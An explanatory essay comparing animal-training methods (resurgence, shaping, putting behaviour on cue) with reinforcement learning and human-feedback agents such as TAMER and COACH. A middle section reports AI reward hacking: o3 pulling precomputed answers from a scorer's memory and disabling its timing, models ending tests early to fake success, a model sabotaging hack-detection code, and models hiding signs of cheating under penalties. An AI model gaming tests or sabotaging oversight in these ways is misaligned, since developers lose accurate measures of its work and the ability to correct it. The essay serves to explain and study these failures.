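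Teaching a replacement, as Martin did with the chimpanzee, makes a burst less likely. But the old behaviour may return if the replacement goes unrewarded, for example when a child asks politely for a toy while a parent is on the telephone. Psychologists call this resurgence. In one study that Fisher and colleagues cite, destructive behaviour returned in four of five children when their requests went unrewarded or suddenly had to be repeated 12 times for each reward.

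Fisher and colleagues use an equation that treats behaviour a little like a moving object, which is harder to stop the more reward it has behind it:

$$\frac{B_t}{B_0} = 10^{-t\,(c + d r + p R_a)/\sqrt{r + R_a}}.$$

The left side is the rate of the old behaviour after $t$ sessions, as a share of its original rate. The old behaviour used to earn rewards at rate $r$, and the replacement now earns them at rate $R_a$. The constant $c$ represents the effect of cutting the link between the old behaviour and its reward, $d$ the effect of the noticeable change when those rewards stop, and $p$ the effect of competition from the replacement's rewards.

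$R_a$ appears twice. In the numerator, it suppresses the old behaviour, but only while the replacement is being rewarded. Under the square root, it makes the old behaviour more persistent, because the replacement was rewarded in the same setting as the old behaviour, and this effect remains after the rewards stop.

As an invented example, let $c = 1$, $d = 0.001$ and $p = 0.02$, with 100 rewards an hour both before and during treatment. After five sessions, the old behaviour falls to 8 per cent of its original rate. If the replacement is not rewarded in the sixth session, the old behaviour rises to 34 per cent. With only 25 rewards an hour during treatment, it would fall to 19 per cent after five sessions and rise to 26 per cent in the sixth. With 100 rewards an hour for 20 sessions instead of five, it would return at about 2 per cent once the rewards stopped.

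The equation therefore implies that therapists can reduce resurgence by rewarding the old behaviour less often in the sessions before treatment, rewarding the replacement less often during treatment, and treating for longer. Fisher and colleagues made all three changes with four young people with autism, aged 3 to 16, and found less resurgence than after ordinary treatment, but they can't tell which change mattered. The result slightly supports Pryor's third law of shaping, which concerns rewarding only some correct responses. Pryor and Chamberland later dropped that law.

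Free rewards should have the same drawback, since the equation doesn't depend on how the animal gets them. An owner who gives a dog a toy on a timer and later stops may find the dog jumping again.

In Pryor's sixth method, the trainer deliberately rewards the unwanted behaviour, adds a cue, and from then on rewards the behaviour only after the cue. According to an excerpt from her book in Time, an animal that has learned this rule tends to stop the behaviour at other times, and the trainer then never gives the cue. Pryor recommends the method for barking, begging and frantic face-licking. It depends on everyone following the rule, because a visitor who pats a dog for jumping up rewards the behaviour without the cue.

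### Catching a model that cheats

In reinforcement learning, developers don't need a functional analysis to find out what reinforces a behaviour in training, because they wrote the reward. But they may not notice when an agent earns it the wrong way. A bicycle going round in circles is easy to spot, while Kelly the dolphin's trainers had to drain a pool to discover her trick, if the story is right. A language model's trick can be buried in hundreds of lines of code, even when the model isn't trying to hide it.

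METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described some of these tricks in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program instead found the correct answer, already computed, in the scoring program's memory and returned it. It also disabled a step that the scorer needed to measure the time correctly.

METR found such cases by having another model screen the records and by reading runs with suspiciously high scores, so it could have missed some. On a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, o3 hacked in 39 of 128 runs, or 30 per cent. On a broader set, mostly software tasks, it hacked in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7 per cent. METR thinks the rates differ partly because RE-Bench lets the model see how the scoring works. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so this comparison is not a functional analysis.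 A better experiment would give the same model the same tasks, with the scoring program visible in half the runs.

METR was testing o3, not training it, so the model received no reward for a high score. The habit presumably came from earlier training, just as a dog once rewarded for jumping at visitors goes on jumping at those who ignore it. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation, because when METR asked o3 whether such solutions fitted the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times. Telling it not to cheat made little difference.

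Instructions work better on some models. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 passed most of a set of tasks that it could pass only by cheating, but a strict instruction reduced its cheating on some of them to about one attempt in a hundred. The instruction also told the model to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. This resembles the chimpanzee's treatment because it gave the model an acceptable alternative as well as a prohibition, and the alternative may account for much of the reduction.

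*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, examines how reward hacking begins. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was a command that ended the test program early and reported success. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

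Ordinary conversation-based safety training made the model behave well in conversation, but much of its misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. An animal trainer would say that the good behaviour was under the control of the wrong cue. The study is somewhat artificial because the documents helped the model find the tricks, although a model that has read much of the internet may already know some of them.

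### Repairs and penalties

The most direct remedy is to repair the task so that the hack no longer earns a reward. Developers can keep the tests where the agent can't alter them, or add hidden tests. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, preventing the hacking also prevented the wider misbehaviour. According to the system card, or technical report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Opus 4 wrote code to fit particular tests 67 per cent less often on average than Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 did so 69 per cent less often. Anthropic had combined several measures, including changes to its training tasks, so the figures don't show how much repairing the tasks achieves alone.

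The arithmetic of GRPO, the training method that compares each answer with others to the same problem, shows which tasks need repairing first. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and one of them is a hack that passes the tests. If the seven honest attempts fail, the average reward is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the hack gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1 - 0.125}{0.33} \approx 2.65,$$

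which is the largest any answer in a group of eight can get. If the honest attempts all pass too, everything ties and the hack gains nothing. Hacks therefore spread fastest on tasks that the model can't yet do, and a curriculum that gets too hard too soon will encourage them.

The same calculation shows when a repair works as extinction. After the repair, a hack that fails while the other seven attempts succeed honestly has an advantage of −2.65 and quickly becomes less likely. But when all eight attempts fail, they tie again, so closing the loophole stops the hack from spreading on that task without making it less likely. To weaken the hack, the developer also has to give the model tasks that it sometimes solves honestly, much like teaching the chimpanzee another way to get juice.

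A penalty can weaken a hack even when every honest attempt fails, as long as the hack is detected. But a model penalised for showing signs of cheating may learn to hide the signs and keep cheating, much as Pryor's show dogs learn to sniff when the handler looks away.

### Asking for the hack

A stranger remedy, called inoculation prompting, leaves the hack in the training and changes the instructions. In October 2025, Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues each published a paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Both teams trained models on examples of unwanted behaviour with prompts that requested it, then tested the models without the request.

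Tan and colleagues, for example, trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with a prompt saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When the prompt was removed after training, the model still wrote in capitals but answered in English. This is probably because the prompt already led the model to answer in Spanish, so training did little to change its general habits. The prompt didn't mention capitals, so the model had to learn to use them.

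Wichers and colleagues applied this to cheating by training models on programs written to pass particular tests without solving the problem, with prompts that asked for such programs. The models later cheated less, when nobody asked them to, than models trained on the same programs with an ordinary prompt. Requests that produced more cheating before training were better at reducing it afterwards.

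These experiments used fixed examples, but MacDiarmid and colleagues tried the method in reinforcement learning, where the model finds its own hacks. One line in the prompt that made hacking acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the model still hacked more than 99 per cent of the time in training. Anthropic compares this with party games such as Mafia, in which people can lie to their friends as part of the game without being liars.

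An animal trainer might compare inoculation prompting with putting a behaviour on cue. Both methods reward an unwanted behaviour when it is requested, in the hope that it will disappear when nobody requests it. But in Pryor's method, the trainer also withholds the reward when the dog barks without being asked. Without this step, the dog would have no reason to keep quiet between cues. Inoculation prompting, as these researchers used it, leaves the step out. Every training example includes the request, so the model is never trained on an unrequested hack that earns no reward.

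Inoculation can work on a language model because the model already understands the request to hack. A dog has to learn what the cue to bark means from when barking is rewarded and when it isn't. A developer could add unrewarded cases to a model's training by mixing in tasks without the request, on which hacks fail or lose points. But this requires a reliable way to catch hacks, which the developer could have used to repair the original tasks. Inoculation is most useful for hacks that the developer can't reliably catch but can describe well enough to request.

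Pryor's last step is never to give the cue again. A dog's owner can do that, but a developer who releases a model can't stop users from asking it to cheat, and the training may have made the model more likely to comply.

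## Attempts to train machines with animal trainers' methods

Inoculation prompting resembles putting a dog's barking on cue, but the resemblance doesn't show that trainers' methods work on machines. Since the 1990s, several groups have tried methods from animal training directly on robots, neural networks and simulated animals.

### Amelia and the robot dog

In *Application of a model of instrumental conditioning to mobile robot control*, Saksida and Touretzky (1997) trained Amelia, a mobile robot with a gripper and a colour camera. Amelia started with an "innate" behaviour, pursuing objects, and the trainer's rewards changed it, for instance by making it much stronger or shifting its direction. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, which they wrote with S. M. Raymond, reports that the robot learned several distinct tasks this way and that their model reproduced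 some of the basic effects seen in animal learning.

Every task was a variation on pursuing an object, so Amelia was more like a dolphin that already comes over to look at a fish than like an agent that starts from nothing. The result is therefore stronger evidence that shaping can adapt an existing skill than that it can build a new one.

In *Robotic clicker training* (2002), Kaplan, Oudeyer and colleagues tried the dog trainer's clicker on an enhanced version of AIBO, Sony's four-legged robot, to teach it unusual behaviours and sequences of actions. A patent on such a method, the European Patent Office's *Autonomous robot* (2006), gives the example of teaching a robot to dig. The trainer leads the robot from "sit" to "hello" to "dig", using a signal like a click to guide it, and gives the main reward only when it digs. For a real dog, the click gets its value from food, but a robot has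 no appetite, so its programmers have to decide what the click and the main reward will do.

Knox and Stone point out that Kaplan's group did not explicitly measure performance. Neither did Bruce Blumberg's group, which taught a simulated dog sequences of actions and verbal cues. Kaplan's work shows that people can clicker-train a robot, but not whether this is quicker or more reliable than other ways of teaching it.

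### Small steps for a memory task

Krueger and Dayan (2009), in *Flexible shaping*, made a proper comparison between a neural network that learned a hard task in small steps and one that started on the whole task. In the task, known as 12-AX, the network receives a stream of the symbols 1, 2, A, B, C, X, Y and Z and must answer "left" or "right" after each. "Right" is correct in only two cases:

- for an X directly after an A, if the latest number was 1
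- for a Y directly after a B, if the latest number was 2

The correct response to the final X is therefore "right" in the sequence 1 C Z A X but "left" in 2 C Z A X. The network has to remember the number for a long time and each letter only until the next symbol.

*Sequential learning in the form of shaping*, a doctoral thesis (Krueger, 2011), describes the lessons in detail. The first four taught the network to remember the number over longer and longer stretches, up to 60 symbols. The next two taught it to respond to whatever followed an A, and then to whatever followed a B. The network started the full task only after these six lessons.

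Networks trained on the full task from the start needed 186 epochs on average, each about 150 symbols long. Networks trained on the lessons first needed the equivalent of 74 epochs for the lessons and 39 more for the full task, a total of 113, or about 40 per cent less. The advantage grew when Krueger allowed up to 40 pairs of letters between one number and the next. Networks trained without the lessons then needed 715 epochs, and these epochs were also much longer.

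But the lessons helped only because Krueger protected what the network had already learned. He gave the network a new block of memory for each new kind of lesson and switched off the earlier blocks, then turned all the blocks on for the full task. When all the memory stayed in use throughout, the network needed 235 epochs on the full task, not counting the lessons, which was more than it needed with no lessons. Doubling the memory reduced this only to 210.

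Pryor's dolphins seem to have needed no such help to remember much of what they had learned. A trainer's sequence of lessons may therefore depend on a kind of memory that a machine lacks unless someone builds it in. Krueger also found that the lessons could improve people's average final performance.

### A button instead of a lever

*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated arena for testing agents on tasks from animal research, including a version of Skinner's lever-pressing experiment. In this version, a button had walls on three sides, and an agent had to approach it from the open side, press it, and then collect the reward that appeared nearby. The agent saw the arena only as a 64-by-64-pixel image from its own position.

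The curriculum changed the agent's starting position in stages. At first the agent was directly in front of the button and likely to bump into it by accident. It then started further away, further still, at varying positions along a line, and finally anywhere in the arena. Each stage also included the earlier ones, which should have limited forgetting. Every agent trained for two million steps, with or without the curriculum, and then took 100 tests on the final task.

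Voudouris and colleagues tried two learning methods, each with and without the curriculum. Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its surroundings, beat a randomly moving agent in both cases and did significantly better with the curriculum. PPO, a widely used method that doesn't learn such a model, did no better than chance in either case, although with the curriculum it learned to solve some of the arrangements during training.

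This is modest support for the curriculum. The paper appears to describe one trained agent per condition, so the 100 tests show that one Dreamer agent was better than another, but not how much two agents trained the same way would differ. The agents also moved to the next stage after 400,000 steps whether or not they had learned the previous one, which few animal trainers would do. PPO might not have failed if each stage had continued until the agent learned it.

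The test is also closer to the reverse curricula for robot arms than to shaping in the trainer's sense, because the reward never changed. At every stage, the agent had to press the button and collect the reward.

### When praise becomes the reward

In these curriculum experiments, programmers decided in advance what counted as success. Other researchers have let people watch an agent and praise or scold it as it learns. The simplest way to use this feedback is to treat it as ordinary reward and have the agent maximise the total. Knox and Stone report that Thomaz and Breazeal built an agent like this for a virtual kitchen, adding the person's feedback to the task's own reward.

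*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) explains the danger with a dog called Fido. His owner wants him to walk along a garden path and into the house, so she gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. This soon gets Fido indoors if he takes each biscuit to mean "yes, that way", but if he only wants as many biscuits as possible, he should stay outside and keep earning them.

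Suppose the path has four squares, and the lesson ends when Fido steps from the last one into the house. Walking straight in from the first square takes four steps and earns him four biscuits. Pacing back and forth between two squares earns him a biscuit every second step, or fifty in a hundred steps. If each step back brought a scolding that cancelled half a biscuit, he would still come out half a biscuit ahead on every round trip. The owner has to either give a biscuit only when Fido goes indoors or make the scolding at least as bad as the biscuit is good, which Ng and colleagues' potentials do automatically.

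People's praise also changes as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues noticed that trainers tend to praise an action that is better than the agent's recent behaviour and criticise one that is worse. This is sensible teaching, but it creates another loop, because an agent that maximised total praise would have reason to keep lapsing and relearning. Suppose a person praises a robot ten times while it learns to follow them, then stops because it now follows well, so the robot earns nothing more for following. If it lapses, is scolded four times and then earns the ten praises again, it gains a net six points, counting each praise as +1 and each scolding as −1.

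An agent would need some record of its past to discover this trick, because the same action earns praise one day and nothing the next. A simpler agent would probably lose the behaviour through extinction, because a trainer satisfied with its following would stop praising it.

### What people mean by a reward

Ho and colleagues used loops like Fido's to find out how people think about rewards. People who expect a learner to maximise its rewards should avoid creating such loops, or remove them once the learner starts to exploit them, but people who use rewards as messages have no reason to do either.

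In the first set of experiments, people gave feedback on single actions by virtual dogs. In the second, they trained one virtual dog programmed to improve over time whatever feedback it received. In the third, they trained programs that learned from the feedback, some by maximising reward and others by treating it as a message about which action was right. In all three, people strongly tended to use rewards as messages. An earlier paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, reached the same conclusion from two experiments with a virtual animal.

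The third set matters most, because people have little reason to change their training methods if the dog improves regardless. The finding also means that the program is as much to blame for loops as the trainer. If people naturally praise each correct step, an engineer can either teach them to stop or build an agent that interprets the praise as they intend it.

### Feedback as a judgement

Knox and Stone's method, TAMER, treats feedback as a judgement of what the agent has just done. The program learns to predict how much praise each action would receive in each situation, then chooses the action with the highest prediction, without adding up the praise it might earn later. On the last square of the path, the agent steps into the house because that step has earned a biscuit and a step back hasn't, even though it could collect fifty biscuits by pacing.

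The program also has to work out which action a person was judging. When Knox and Stone tested TAMER on a simulated car that had to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action separately. The program therefore spread each piece of feedback over the car's actions from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. A dolphin can't correct for its trainer's reaction time, so the trainer has to blow the whistle promptly.

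Nine people used TAMER to train agents to play Tetris. After two practice runs, their agents were clearing about 66 lines a game by the third game. Among the automatic methods Knox and Stone compared, one had reached 50 lines after 120 games. Others learned nothing in their first hundred games or more but eventually did far better, and the best cleared more than 586,000 lines a game after 3,000 games. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Human feedback seems most useful here for getting an agent started, and Knox and Stone suggest using the game's score for later refinement.

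Researchers have since applied TAMER to more practical tasks. MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement* describes a system that lets people without technical training teach a humanoid robot, Nexi, to follow someone, keep a comfortable distance in conversation and look away.

### Feedback as a comparison

TAMER's prediction can go out of date when a trainer's standards rise. Knox and Stone suspected that this would happen, though they hadn't tested it, and chose a learning method that could adjust to new feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, instead made rising standards part of the method. Their program, COACH, treats feedback as an estimate of an action's advantage,

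$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

where $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then carries on as usual, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is what it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. GRPO estimates an advantage by comparing a model's answers with one another. In COACH, a person makes the comparison.

Suppose a robot is learning to follow someone, and that standing still is worth 0, lagging behind 5 and keeping pace 10.

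| What the robot usually does | Usual value | Advantage of lagging behind | Advantage of keeping pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still 80% of the time, lags behind 20% | 1 | +4 | +9 |
| Lags behind 80% of the time, keeps pace 20% | 6 | −1 | +4 |
| Always keeps pace | 10 | −5 | 0 |

The trainer first praises the robot for lagging behind, later mildly criticises it for lagging, and finally gives no feedback when it keeps pace. This is much like a dolphin trainer raising the criterion. COACH makes an action more or less likely in proportion to the feedback, so giving none at the end leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged. The robot also gains nothing by lapsing and relearning, because COACH isn't designed to maximise praise.

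*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH converges if the trainer's feedback equals the advantage of the agent's action. The proof uses the fact that the advantages of an agent's actions, weighted by how often it takes them, always average zero. Real feedback is cruder. For example, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to larger neural networks, a trainer could give only +1, 0 or −1.

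*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, a 2021 survey, reports that a person also used COACH to teach a physical robot, the small wheeled TurtleBot, behaviours such as navigating and following. The trainer taught some behaviours in parts, then combined the parts.

### The meaning of silence

Neither repair uses silence as feedback, though animal trainers rely on it. A dolphin trainer tells the animal that it has made a mistake mainly by not blowing the whistle. TAMER ignores silence because the person may have stopped paying attention, and in COACH a feedback of zero changes nothing.

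A dolphin trainer who tried to shape a TAMER agent could therefore get stuck. If she had praised a rough attempt and now withheld praise until the agent did better, the agent would still predict praise for the rough attempt and would probably keep repeating it. Knox and Stone expect the trainer to give negative feedback, which lowers the prediction until the agent tries something else. Many marine mammal trainers avoid punishment, so they would have to change how they train.

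Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed two programs that take the trainer's habits into account, because some people use silence as a signal. Suppose one trainer is silent after 20 per cent of correct actions and 90 per cent of wrong ones. If an action is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence lowers the chance that it was right to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.9} \approx 18\%.$$

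With another trainer, who mostly scolds mistakes and says nothing after correct actions, the two figures might be reversed, and silence would raise the chance that an action was correct to 82 per cent. A program that always treated silence the same way would misinterpret one of the two trainers.

### Would a professional do better?

A trainer's skill matters even when the task is simple and feedback is limited to two keys. In the test with the simulated car, the agents of the five best trainers consistently beat the automatic methods, while those of the five worst did somewhat worse than the better-tuned automatic method. Technical knowledge doesn't explain the difference, since the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen, though four people are too few to be sure.

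Knox and Stone didn't compare professional animal trainers with novices. Fido's path would be a good task for this comparison, because professionals learn to stop rewarding early steps once the animal can do more. If they did the same with a virtual dog, they should create fewer loops than novices. But they might do worse than novices with TAMER if they gave no feedback while waiting for a better attempt.
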